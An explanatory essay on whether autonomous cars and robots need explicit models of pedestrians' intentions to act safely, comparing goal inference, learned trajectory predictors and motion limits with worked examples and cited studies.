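# Does safe AI behavior around people require explicit models of human intentions?

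## What the question asks, and three answers to it

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, factory arms and home robots all move close to people, and each has to choose its motion before anyone can know what those people will do next. Some engineers build machines that estimate what a person wants. Others train networks to forecast movement from recordings of past movement. Others restrict the machine's speed and position so that it can cope with whatever the person does. Researchers disagree about whether safety depends on estimating what people want, partly because they use some words differently.

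A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. Thirty metres ahead, a little over two seconds away, a woman stands at the kerb beside a bus stop, facing the road. She may be waiting for a bus or for a gap in the traffic, and the two look much alike. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) found that prediction models did markedly worse on standing pedestrians than on walking ones.

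Her *goal* is the place or outcome she is trying to reach, such as the pharmacy across the street or a seat on the next bus. Her *intention* is what she has decided to do. Rasouli and Kotseruba treat intention as a state of mind, which nobody can observe directly. Someone who wants to reach a shop on the other side still intends to cross while she waits for a signal or a safe gap. If the woman is going to the pharmacy, she will step off the kerb sooner or later, and the car has reason to slow down now. If she wants the bus, she will probably stay put. The bus stop is itself a clue, and *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) describes a system by Schneemann and colleagues that used the pedestrian's position relative to waiting areas such as bus stops as one of its inputs.

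*Attention* is what she is looking at or aware of, especially whether she has noticed the car. If she intends to cross and has seen the car, she will probably let it pass. If she is reading her phone, she may walk out in front of it, so the car should brake sooner. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, lists awareness of the robot among the cues a predictor can use. Looking is an ambiguous cue, though. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), a study of how drivers and pedestrians communicate, found that head orientation and attentive behaviour strongly indicate an intention to cross, but that a crossing does not always follow. Where there was no traffic signal, people mostly crossed when the driver slowed or stopped, so the car's own braking helps determine whether she acts on her intention.

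An *action* is an observable event, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car. Her action may not match her intention. She may want to cross but get no chance before the car passes, or she may enter the road without wanting to cross. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Gautam and Saripalli, 2023) gives the example of a person at a bus stop who steps into the road to check for the bus. A vehicle that relies on movement alone might mistake the step for the start of a crossing, which could lead to a needless hard stop. But a car that correctly inferred she was waiting for the bus, and kept its speed for that reason, could hit her because she is still in the road.

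A *trajectory* is more detailed still. It gives the positions she will occupy over the next few seconds and the time she will be at each. The car may have room to steer round her if she takes one step out and back, but not if she walks steadily to the far side. In *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, a study from the car supplier Bosch, Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) consider trajectories seen from above the best form of prediction for an automated car, because the software that picks the car's response usually relies on them.

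Published work often blurs these terms. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that "intention prediction" and "action prediction" were almost equally common in the literature, and that with few exceptions both meant predicting actions. A high score for "intention" may therefore show only that a model can predict whether the pedestrian will later be filmed crossing. When datasets have separate intention labels, the labels record onlookers' judgments of what the pedestrian intended.

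### From sensing to steering

Driving software has traditionally handled a scene like this in a series of steps, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. Perception software uses sensor data to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and velocities. In this scene, it detects one pedestrian standing still thirty metres ahead. Prediction software forecasts where she will be over the next several seconds. Planning software uses the forecast to choose a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and control software turns that trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If the system estimates her intention, it would normally do so in the prediction step.

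How far ahead a car must forecast depends on the task. According to Herman and colleagues, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians generally forecasts only one to two seconds ahead and typically extrapolates from the person's current motion. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 to 28 metres in that time. To slow early and gently, as a defensive human driver would, the car needs a longer forecast, and if a pedestrian is standing still, her current motion provides little to extrapolate from.

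Information can also get lost between the steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the connections between them as brittle. Engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning, prediction may produce futures that the planner cannot use, and the planner may work from a delayed or simplified picture of the scene. The camera image might clearly show the woman turning her head, while the planner receives only a box with a velocity.

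End-to-end driving merges the steps by training the whole system toward the final driving behaviour. Some of these systems go almost directly from camera to steering wheel. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes methods that have no separate perception and prediction steps, and others that learn object detection or future occupancy as side tasks. Guan and colleagues define the term more broadly, counting a system as end-to-end if training couples its parts around the driving plan, even if it keeps plenty of internal structure. The robotaxi company Waymo takes this approach. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training signals pass through every component, but which still outputs predictions of other road users' behaviour alongside the car's own trajectory. Knowing that a car drives "end-to-end" therefore tells us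 very little about whether it forecasts the woman's movements, let alone estimates her intention.

### What counts as a model of intentions

In the plainest sense, a system has an explicit model of intentions when its designers gave it a variable that represents them. The variable might be the probability that the woman intends to cross, or a list of her possible destinations with a probability for each. The system updates these probabilities as she moves and uses them to help set its speed. An engineer can log them and, after a crash, compare them with what she did.

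A trained network may also have an implicit model of people's goals, meaning that its internal activity carries information about them even though nobody designed a place for it. To look for this information, researchers record the activity without changing the network, then fit a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, to recover some fact from it. If the probe succeeds, the activity contained that information. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) used probes to find interpretable features inside motion-forecasting networks, then changed the forecasts by shifting the internal activity along the directions that matched those features.

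Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, using networks that drive a simulated car. They divided the car's field of view into an eight-by-eight grid and trained probes to predict which square a neighbouring vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes on the networks' internal activity did better than probes on the raw input, mostly for simple manoeuvres. So the networks had learned something about where other vehicles were heading, but a vehicle's future position is much less informative than a pedestrian's goal.

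Finally, a machine may merely behave as if it understood people. A car that slows at every bus stop looks considerate to the people waiting, but it would slow even if the stop were empty. Good behaviour in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that a car understands people. Jeon and colleagues point out that a crude rule, such as following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, works in most scenes but can fail critically in rare ones. In their simulated near-collisions, networks with good overall driving scores often formed a prediction of the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected mistaken predictions inside the network, the plans they decoded from it shifted toward safer trajectories, which suggests that the predictions affect the driving when they form in time.

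### What "required" and "safe" can mean

The claim that safety requires an explicit intention model may mean that safety is impossible without one. A single counterexample refutes that claim. A slow delivery robot that stops whenever anyone comes within five metres will hardly ever run into a person, and it does this without estimating anyone's intentions.

The claim may instead be that safety is *impractical* without such a model, because the machine can be safe only by being useless. The same robot would never deliver anything on a crowded pavement. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point that overly cautious cars sacrifice mobility, so developers have to balance caution against mobility.

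Or the claim may be that nobody can *verify* safety without an explicit model of human intentions. A car might drive well for years without its engineers being able to explain why. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) raises this worry about networks that go straight from raw pixels to steering commands. Waymo's remedy is a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. So the need for something checkable does not by itself show that a model of intentions is needed.

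"Safe" is just as slippery. In everyday speech it often means free of any danger, which for a car would mean no collision ever. Nolte and colleagues call this the absolute notion of safety, and it does not survive the scene at the kerb. Assume, as round figures for illustration, that the car starts braking half a second after the woman moves and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From a speed of *v* metres per second it needs a distance of

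*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/14

metres to stop, which comes to about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. If she steps into the car's path closer than that and stays there, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Slowing down shortens the distance, but as the car draws level with her the gap shrinks to nothing, and no moving car can stop in no distance at all. Only a car that keeps out of her reach, or never passes her, can offer a guarantee.

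A weaker standard is that the machine causes no collisions, but then the argument is about what counts as causing one. The nearest regulatory idea in the review by Nolte and colleagues comes from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and singles out collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This implies that some other collisions will still happen. It is surely foreseeable that someone will step off the kerb at a bus stop. Under Rule 206 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers should pass bus stops carefully and slowly because pedestrians may emerge suddenly into the road, and this applies whatever the pedestrians intend.

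Regulators of automated driving mostly accept a third standard, which requires risk to stay below a set level, and they base that level on human drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text, defined unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A UN forum approved global rules in June 2026 that require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still treated the text as a draft, which countries may decline to apply.

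Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so slowing down reduces risk by making a collision both less likely and less severe. According to the Highway Code, a pedestrian hit by a vehicle at 20 mph has a 1 in 20 chance of being killed, and one hit at 40 mph will probably be killed. A manufacturer could try to meet a limit on overall risk with or without an intention model.

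### The three views

According to the goal-inference view, machines near people must estimate what those people are trying to do and base their actions on that estimate. The usual tool is inverse planning, which works back from a person's movements to the goal that would make those movements sensible. The car would use the woman's stillness and her distance from the kerb to estimate how likely she is to want the bus rather than the pharmacy, and would set its speed accordingly.

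Supporters of learned predictors hold that a network trained on enough recorded behaviour can forecast people's motion, or drive the car itself, well enough for safety. They say it needs no built-in account of why people move. Training can pick up any traces a person's goal leaves in their posture and movement, without anyone labelling them as signs of a goal. Waymo leans towards this view and prefers that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

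The third view is that limits on the machine's motion are enough. Engineers work out where a person could physically or reasonably be at each future moment, and keep the machine slow enough or far enough away to avoid hitting them. The car would allow for the woman at the bus stop stepping into the road, whether she was heading for the bus or the pharmacy.

Rudenko and colleagues sort prediction methods into three families that roughly match these three answers. Planning-based methods model people's goals, pattern-based methods learn from recorded trajectories, and physics-based methods project motion forward with explicit equations. The match is loosest for physics-based methods, because projecting a person's current velocity gives one expected position, while a motion bound has to cover every position the person could plausibly reach. The same choice arises away from roads, such as when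 a factory worker reaches out near a robot arm. The arm's software could estimate which part the worker wants, forecast the hand's path from thousands of recorded reaches, or slow the arm whenever a hand comes near.

Working systems mix these approaches. Waymo pairs a learned driving model with its checking layer. The company describes that layer as AI-based too, so it is more than a simple limit on motion.

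The three views disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether estimating a person's intention or attention improves predictions that already use their movement and surroundings. The second is how well each approach works under distribution shift, when a machine meets situations unlike those in its training data. The third is how slowly a cautious machine must move if it doesn't guess what people want. The fourth is what happens after an error, such as when a car assigns a high probability to a woman "waiting for the bus" and she steps into the road.

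## The view that machines must infer people's goals

When people walk towards a shop, reach for a screwdriver or step aside for a pram, an onlooker who knows their reason can often tell what they will do next. Supporters of goal inference think that machines near people need the same kind of knowledge. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, draws an analogy with physics. A robot that handles objects plans with a theory of how objects behave, whether engineers wrote it as an equation or a network learned it. Dragan argues that a robot working among people will likewise need a theory of mind to predict what they will think, want and do.

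The argument rests partly on the fact that people with different goals can move in similar ways. Someone stepping off the kerb to check for a bus looks at first like someone starting to cross, but two seconds later the first person is back at the stop and the second is in the middle of the lane. A forecast that averages these outcomes places the person between the two positions, where neither will be. Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, point out this weakness in predictors that output a single best-fitting path. A model with a variable for the goal can predict a separate path for each goal and use clues other than speed, such as a bus coming into view, to update the probability of each path.

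Inferring people's goals may also help predict their movements in places where no pedestrians have been recorded. If builders fence off the middle of a square, a forecaster that has learned that people take short routes and avoid obstacles can work out new paths around the fence, while one that has learned only the usual paths is of little use. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) claimed this advantage in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, both for familiar places that have physically changed and for different places.

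A named estimate also lets engineers check more than a single crash. They can gather every case where a car gave a 3% probability of "wants to cross" and count how many of those people crossed. The check is imperfect because a person who wanted to cross but found no gap and walked on leaves no record of that goal.

### Working back from a step to a goal

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a mathematical model of inverse planning as an account of how people understand one another.

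The model needs a rule for how someone with a known goal would move. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard description of a planning problem. It lists the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, and what each action costs. In their version every move costs roughly its own length until the person arrives, so the cheapest plan is the shortest route. Nobody follows the cheapest plan perfectly, and the rule allows for that:

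P(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person in situation *s* with goal *g* takes action *a*. *Q* is the value of that action, here minus the total cost of taking it and then continuing to the goal. The software turns these values into probabilities using the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax, which divides the exponential for each available action by the sum of the exponentials for all of them. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly differences in cost affect the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and when β is large the modelled person almost always takes the best one.

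Bayes' rule then runs the reasoning backwards. Each goal starts with a prior probability, perhaps from how many people usually visit it, and every observed step multiplies that probability by how likely the step would be for someone with that goal:

P(*g* | steps so far) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × P(*a*₂ | *s*₂, *g*) × …

To forecast, the software plans forwards from the person's current position to each goal and weights the results:

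P(next step) = Σ P(next step | *g*) × P(*g* | steps so far), summed over the goals

A walker at a street corner wants to reach either a shop 10 metres along the pavement or a café 10 metres across the road, at right angles to the pavement. The two goals are equally likely at the start, each metre walked reduces the walker's reward by one unit, and the walker can take a 1-metre step in either direction. If the walker wants the shop, a step along the pavement leaves 9 metres to go, for a total of 10. A step into the road leaves √(10² + 1²) metres, or about 10.05, for a total of 11.05. The wrong step therefore reduces the reward by an extra 1.05 units. At β = 1, the walker is e^1.05, or about 2.9, times as likely to take the right step as the wrong one, which gives probabilities of 74% and 26%. If the walker wants the café, the same figures apply with the steps swapped.

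When the walker takes a step along the pavement, the odds that the walker is heading for the shop rise by a factor of about 2.9. If that factor stays the same, the probability rises from 50% to 74% after one step, 89% after two, and 96% after three, when the odds are about 23 to 1. The factor grows slightly as the walker gets further from the café, and recalculating it from each new position gives 97% after three steps.

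The forecast of the next step is much less certain than the inference about the goal. After those three steps, the model puts the probability that the fourth will be into the road at about 27%, though the probability that the walker wants the café is only 3% or 4%. Most of that 27% comes from walkers who want the shop, because at β = 1 they go the wrong way about a quarter of the time. β therefore controls both how quickly the evidence identifies the goal and how uncertain the next step remains once the goal is known. At β = 0.1, three steps along the pavement would raise the probability that the walker wants the shop only to 58%.

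The value of β depends on the units of cost. If the example measured distance in centimetres, β would be 0.01 for the same walker. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes software that infers which target a person is steering a cursor towards. Its developers fitted β to 1,968 recorded cursor paths and got 10. Their cost combined the angle of the person's input with distance, so the higher β does not mean that cursor users are ten times as rational as the walker.

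That system's results also suggest how quickly such inferences become reliable. On 194 paths not used to fit it, the system picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% after three-quarters. A car has to infer the target early, because a pedestrian a quarter of the way across a 7-metre road is already 1.75 metres into it.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They showed 16 participants short animations of a circle moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap. When the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants judged a goal just behind the wall less likely, as the model predicted, because anyone heading there would have taken the shortcut. The experiment provides evidence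 about how observers infer goals, but because the researchers laid out the circles' routes themselves, it cannot show how often the same reasoning would identify the goals of real pedestrians.

The version that best matched the participants' judgments allowed goals to change. If the walker at the street corner takes three steps along the pavement, then turns and steps into the road, the basic model still gives the shop a probability of about 90%, because the three earlier steps outweigh the new one. Baker and colleagues add a parameter γ for the chance that the person changes goals after each action. The model weights old and new movements almost equally when γ is near zero, and counts only the latest movement when γ is one. In the examples they show, γ is 0.25 and β is 2.

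### Learning what people care about

Distance is a crude measure of cost because walkers also avoid puddles, traffic and crowds. Engineers cannot easily say how many extra metres someone would walk to avoid a puddle. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such costs from recorded behaviour, usually as rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Rudenko and colleagues call methods that learn the reward from recordings "inverse planning", and methods whose designers write it by hand "forward planning". Either kind of reward can be used to compute the *Q* values for inferring a goal.

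The usual version comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to infer drivers' routes and destinations from partial journeys. It extends the Boltzmann idea from single actions to whole paths, so that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Deo and Trivedi describe how to fit the rewards when the scene is a grid. The software guesses the reward of each kind of square, computes how often simulated walkers would visit each one, and compares those visits with the recorded ones. If real people spent more time on the pavement than the simulated walkers, the software raises the reward for pavement. It repeats this process until the simulated and recorded visits roughly agree.

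The reward can transfer to a street with a different layout because it attaches to features such as pavement rather than particular coordinates. But matching the recordings does not establish that the software has found people's motives. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The maximum-entropy method chooses one by assuming as little as possible beyond the data. People who keep close to the buildings may dislike traffic or like shop windows, and recordings from shopping hours may fit both explanations. The two explanations predict different paths at night, when the shops are dark.

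Chandra and colleagues also use a broad definition of a goal. They give every member of a crowd a separate reward function, because some people care more about avoiding collisions and others about arriving quickly. They call this modelling intent explicitly, in contrast to networks that forecast trajectories. The reward function's terms are distances between people, departures from a reference path and changes in movement, so it describes how a person walks at least as much as where they want to go. An engineer can read the weights on these terms but can't check them against an observed event, as one could with a predicted destination. The method also assumes that people move at constant velocity. This simplification made its calculations break down until the researchers accepted less randomness in the modelled behaviour.

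### Goals that nobody listed

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals it starts with. If the walker at the corner is heading for a friend in a parked car, the probabilities for the shop and the café will still add up to 100%. Early pedestrian predictors had this weakness. According to Deo and Trivedi, the maximum-entropy methods that followed Ziebart and colleagues needed a goal fixed in advance, and they predicted which squares a person would pass through but not when.

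Deo and Trivedi's own system learns to identify likely goals. A network assigns each square of a 25-by-25 grid one reward for passing through and another for stopping. The modelled person can move to a neighbouring square or take an "end" action, which makes the current square the goal. Doorways, parked cars and places where a path leaves the scene are likely to have high stopping rewards, and squares in the direction of travel are more likely goals than those behind. The system samples many plans from this model, and a second network turns them into timed trajectories. A car using the system can therefore propose destinations on a street that is new to it, even if no engineer has marked them on a map.

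Another way to propose destinations is to look at the pedestrian. *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, by Rehder and Kloeden, treated the destination as a hidden variable, which turns prediction into a planning problem. In *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks*, Rehder, Wirth and colleagues (2017) then trained a network to estimate up to eight possible destinations from camera images of the person and their recent positions. A planning network predicts how the person would get there. The researchers tested the system on real street video, using roughly 400 pedestrian tracks for training and testing together. Its forecasts lost accuracy over three seconds much more slowly than those of a standard filter that extrapolated from motion, but in the first second they were more spread out than the filter's. Goal inference helped with the longer forecasts that a car needs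 to slow down early, and the researchers found that the destination estimate mattered most.

These replies answer the objection that someone must list the goals by hand, but they answer it less well when the purpose is not a place. For example, a person who turns round to pick up a dropped glove has a destination only after the glove has fallen. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) addresses the case where neither the target's goal nor its way of moving is known in advance. Its method lets the intention change from moment to moment and updates about 547 times a second on the researchers' hardware, so it can drop a mistaken guess quickly. But it bases its forecasts on the probabilities of candidate goals, so it cannot assign probability to a purpose that no candidate represents. Evidence about failures is needed to show how cars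 behave when the true goal is missing.

### Mistakes that are not noise

The Boltzmann rule treats every departure from the best path as a random slip, and worse slips as less likely. Rudenko and colleagues acknowledge that their field assumes people are goal-directed, close to optimal and not erratic, because prediction would otherwise be much harder or might have no well-defined answer. These are reasons for researchers to adopt the assumption, but a drunk, a small child or someone chasing a dog may not fit it.

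People also make mistakes for reasons. *Where Do You Think You're Going?: Inferring Beliefs about Dynamics from Behavior* identifies near-optimal behaviour as a central assumption of inverse reinforcement learning and proposes inferring what people believe about how things move. Suppose a pedestrian thinks an approaching car is doing 30 km/h when it is doing 50. Stepping out may be the best choice given that belief. A model with no variable for the belief must treat the step as a rare slip or as evidence that the person doesn't mind being hit, and neither interpretation would help it predict when another pedestrian will make the same mistake.

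One reply from supporters is that assuming people choose optimally may do little harm over a few seconds. Rehder and colleagues observed that human motion planning "is no real optimization system" and built a second version of their planning network to allow for people who take poor routes. The version that assumed optimal choices did slightly better. But their data were ordinary street scenes, so the result provides little evidence about the unusual behaviour that worries critics.

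A wrong model can also be useful if the machine keeps correcting itself. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 participants shared a route-planning puzzle with a robot avatar. One version of the robot assumed the person would follow the best joint plan and stuck to its own part whatever happened. Another made the same false assumption but replanned each time the person reached a target, and its teams finished significantly faster. A third inferred the person's next target and changed its plan before the person got there, and it did better still. The experiment is good evidence that goal inference helps cooperation, but it transfers less easily to driving, where a car, unlike a player in the puzzle, may have no time to recover from a bad guess.

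A third reply is to plan for behaviour that is unlikely under the current belief. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a planner for cars approaching pedestrians hidden from view. It keeps many simulated versions of the pedestrian, and before choosing an action it makes some of them surge forward, reverse or freeze, whatever they had been doing. The car then weighs its options against these possibilities as well as the likely ones. This protects against some errors in the model of people, but engineers have to choose which unexpected movements to simulate. Adding these movements also brings the method closer to a motion bound.

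### Choosing an action without knowing the goal

A car that has estimated people's goals must still decide what to do. *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement. The car estimates a 51% probability that he will stay there and a 49% probability that he will cross. If it acts on the more likely intention, it accelerates to pass him. A moment later he turns towards the road, the estimated probability of crossing rises to 65%, and the car brakes, but it is now going too fast to stop in time.

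A planner that weighed the losses from both outcomes would not have accelerated. Suppose that slowing down means a loss of 1 unit, and that driving on at speed means a loss of 1,000 if the person crosses and nothing otherwise. At a 49% chance of crossing, driving on has an expected loss of 490. In the street-corner example, three steps along the pavement left about a 4% chance that the walker wanted the café, so the expected loss would still be about 40. The chance has to fall below 1 in 1,000 before driving on is the better choice. At β = 1 that takes six or seven steps, by which time the walker has nearly reached the shop. On these figures, the inference lets the car go faster only once the evidence is overwhelming, and whether it should then do so depends on whether the true chance is as low as the estimate.

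Averaging over the pedestrians' possible goals ignores the fact that the car will soon have more information. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, accounts for this by extending the Markov decision process to cases where the planner cannot observe part of the situation, here the pedestrians' goals. The planner keeps a probability for each possible goal. For each action, it calculates which observations might follow, how each would change those probabilities and what it would do next. It then chooses the action with the best average result across these possibilities. Slowing down briefly can be worthwhile even if a person probably won't cross, when the next half-second is likely to show whether they will.

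Bai and colleagues applied this idea to a robot golf cart in a busy university plaza. They built on *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, by Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, which assumed a finite set of intentions and used a separate motion model for each. The golf cart's possible goals for pedestrians were building entrances, shops, restaurants and a bus stop, with an extra "goal" for standing still. The model of walking was simpler than Baker's. Each pedestrian headed straight for a goal at a steady speed, with some random error. No goal's probability could drop to zero, so the cart could revise its estimate when someone changed their mind.

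In one run, a man walking across the plaza slowed and stopped to make a phone call. The probability that he was standing still became the highest, but the cart kept slowing down because he might set off again and a mistake would have serious consequences. It accelerated past him only when little doubt remained.

The planner cannot search every branch, because even with three actions (accelerate, hold speed or decelerate) and only the six nearest pedestrians, there were about 10³¹ possible observations at each step. Bai and colleagues instead used an algorithm that samples a limited number of possible futures, and it chose an action three times a second. The amount of computation needed has remained a problem in denser traffic. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a planner that scales to many road users by representing their current and predicted positions on grid maps.

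Bai and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulated trials with pedestrians recorded in the plaza, comparing the planner with a simple controller that set its speed by the distance to the nearest pedestrian. A near miss meant coming within half a metre of someone at more than 1 metre per second. As supporters of goal inference would hope, the planner had both a lower near-miss rate (0.43% against 1.92%) and a shorter average journey (39 seconds against 48).

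The comparison cannot show that inferring goals produced the gain, because the planner also looked far ahead and the simple controller did not. A planner that looked equally far ahead using forecasts without goals might have done as well, but Bai and colleagues did not test one. They call the controller's model very weak. The demonstration also relied on limits that applied whatever people intended. The golf cart never exceeded 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and an emergency brake came on whenever a pedestrian was within half a metre.

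### When people react to the machine

The recorded pedestrians in those simulations did not react to the cart. Bai and colleagues did not consider this a major flaw, because their planner did not model such reactions either. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) say that such a vehicle acts conservatively most of the time because these reactions are missing. A planner that assumes nobody will make way has to wait for a gap that a real crowd might have opened for it. *Autonomous Driving among Many Pedestrians* describes a later planner that models both where each pedestrian is going and how they adjust to the vehicle and to others nearby.

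Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, go further by letting a car make use of people's reactions. They learn a driver's reward function through inverse reinforcement learning and assume that the driver will respond to the car by choosing the best action for that reward. The car predicts the driver's response to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan that best serves its own objective given that response. Without any instructions about signalling, the car merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Dragan reports that in a driving simulator, real users' responses earned the car significantly more reward than it received when it treated people as obstacles.

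This research supports a narrower claim than "safety requires inferring goals", namely that a machine without a model of people is impractical, though it may be safe. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later journal paper, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) describe the traditional approach of predicting other cars' paths and staying clear of them as "physically safe", but object that it makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. Dragan gives similar examples of cars that never manage to merge onto a motorway, or that sit at a four-way stop while everyone else goes.

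A car that relies on people's reactions can take on a new risk. If it merges because the driver behind should brake, its safety depends on that driver seeing it and braking. In the best-response model, people know what the car is about to do, but a driver looking at a phone or a pedestrian facing the other way does not.

Supporters answer that the car can estimate a driver's style or attention as it goes, and choose actions partly for what they reveal. Dragan describes a planner that adds to its usual objective a bonus for the expected reduction in the car's uncertainty about the person, measured as entropy. A car using this planner would nudge towards a neighbouring lane, because an attentive driver there would brake and a distracted one would carry on. In the 2018 work, Sadigh and colleagues found that this kind of probing significantly outperformed passive observation.

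Chen and colleagues examined when such probing goes too far. Ten licensed drivers each drove a simulator eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively, beside a robot car that an experimenter controlled. If the robot car held back, the human driver kept a steady speed and revealed nothing. If it started to change lanes, conservative drivers slowed down and aggressive ones sped up. When the two cars were very close, drivers had too little time to react and said they felt unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore scaled the reward for each probing action by how often a careful human expert took that action in the same situation. In their preliminary simulations, probing made driving more efficient, and the expert's guidance also made it safer.

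The car also has to account for its uncertainty about the other driver's intentions while the two react to each other. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) tested a robot that had to infer an opponent's intentions at an intersection. A robot that planned with its full range of beliefs about the opponent kept a greater minimum distance than one that planned with only its best guess. The best-guess robot committed to aggressive moves, and sometimes it and the opponent tried to enter the intersection at the same time and had to brake.

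Most of this evidence comes from encounters between vehicles, where a car can edge towards a lane and still pull back, and the people on both sides are protected by their vehicles. A car could probe the woman at the bus stop by creeping forward to see whether she steps back. If she has not noticed the car, her failure to react is informative, but the car is now closer to her.

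## The view that learned predictors are enough

People step into roads to catch a hat, to let a pushchair past, or because they have misjudged the speed of a car. Engineers can't list every reason, and a goal-inference model can only assign probabilities to the reasons they include. Supporters of learned predictors would rather collect examples. A recording of someone stepping out after a hat can improve a network's forecasts even if nobody knows why the person stepped out.

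A network also needs no theory of how people make mistakes. In the street-corner example, the inverse-planning model gave a 27% chance that the walker's fourth step would be into the road, mainly because it allowed for random slips. Suppose a network is trained on data from ten thousand walkers who have just taken three steps along that pavement, and 3% of them step into the road next. Its forecast will approach 3%, whether those people wanted the café, were drunk or had dropped a glove.

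The same argument has a mathematical form. Let *o* be everything the car has observed, *u* an action it might take, and *f* a possible future for the people nearby. A car that minimises its expected loss picks the *u* with the lowest value of

Σ Loss(*u*, *f*) × P(*f* | *o*, *u*), summed over the futures

The person's goal does not appear in P(*f* | *o*, *u*). A goal-inference model computes these probabilities by making a forecast for each goal and averaging the forecasts, while a network can learn the probabilities directly from recordings. If the two produce the same probabilities, they justify the same action, and representing the goal explicitly adds nothing to safety.

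The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a more radical view in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it (cited in Richens, Abel and colleagues, *General agents contain world models*, 2025). Supporters of learned predictors can instead rely on the weaker claim in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

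The argument depends heavily on the condition that the probabilities agree. Data on ten thousand ordinary walkers may include nobody chasing a hat, and the learned probabilities may be wrong under distribution shift. The dependence on *u* is also a problem, because recordings contain little about how pedestrians would respond to a manoeuvre that drivers rarely try.

### How a trajectory predictor works

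*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes a predictor from Waymo whose design researchers still use. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026), for instance, uses it to forecast motion in simulated traffic.

To forecast what a person or vehicle will do, the network takes in that road user's recent positions, velocities and accelerations, and the size of the box that encloses it. It also takes in similar details for a fixed number of the nearest other road users, the road layout as short line segments, and the state of nearby traffic lights. The software shifts and rotates the scene so that the road user being forecast is always at the centre and facing the same way, which lets the network apply what it learned at one kerb to another. A learned layer then converts each item, such as one neighbour at one moment or one piece of kerb, into a list of numbers of a standard length.

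The network next has to work out which items bear on which. It does this with a calculation that engineers call attention, which has nothing to do with whether a pedestrian has noticed the car. For every item *i*, the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, each a list of numbers. It compares the item's query with the key of every item *j* to get a weight:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

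Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the formula again uses the softmax, applied to relevance instead of reward. The item's new description is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If pedestrians in the recordings tend to wait for approaching vans, training can increase the weight on a van's value when a pedestrian's description is updated. After several rounds, the description of the woman at the bus stop reflects the van, the kerb and the traffic light together, though nobody wrote a rule about pedestrians and vans.

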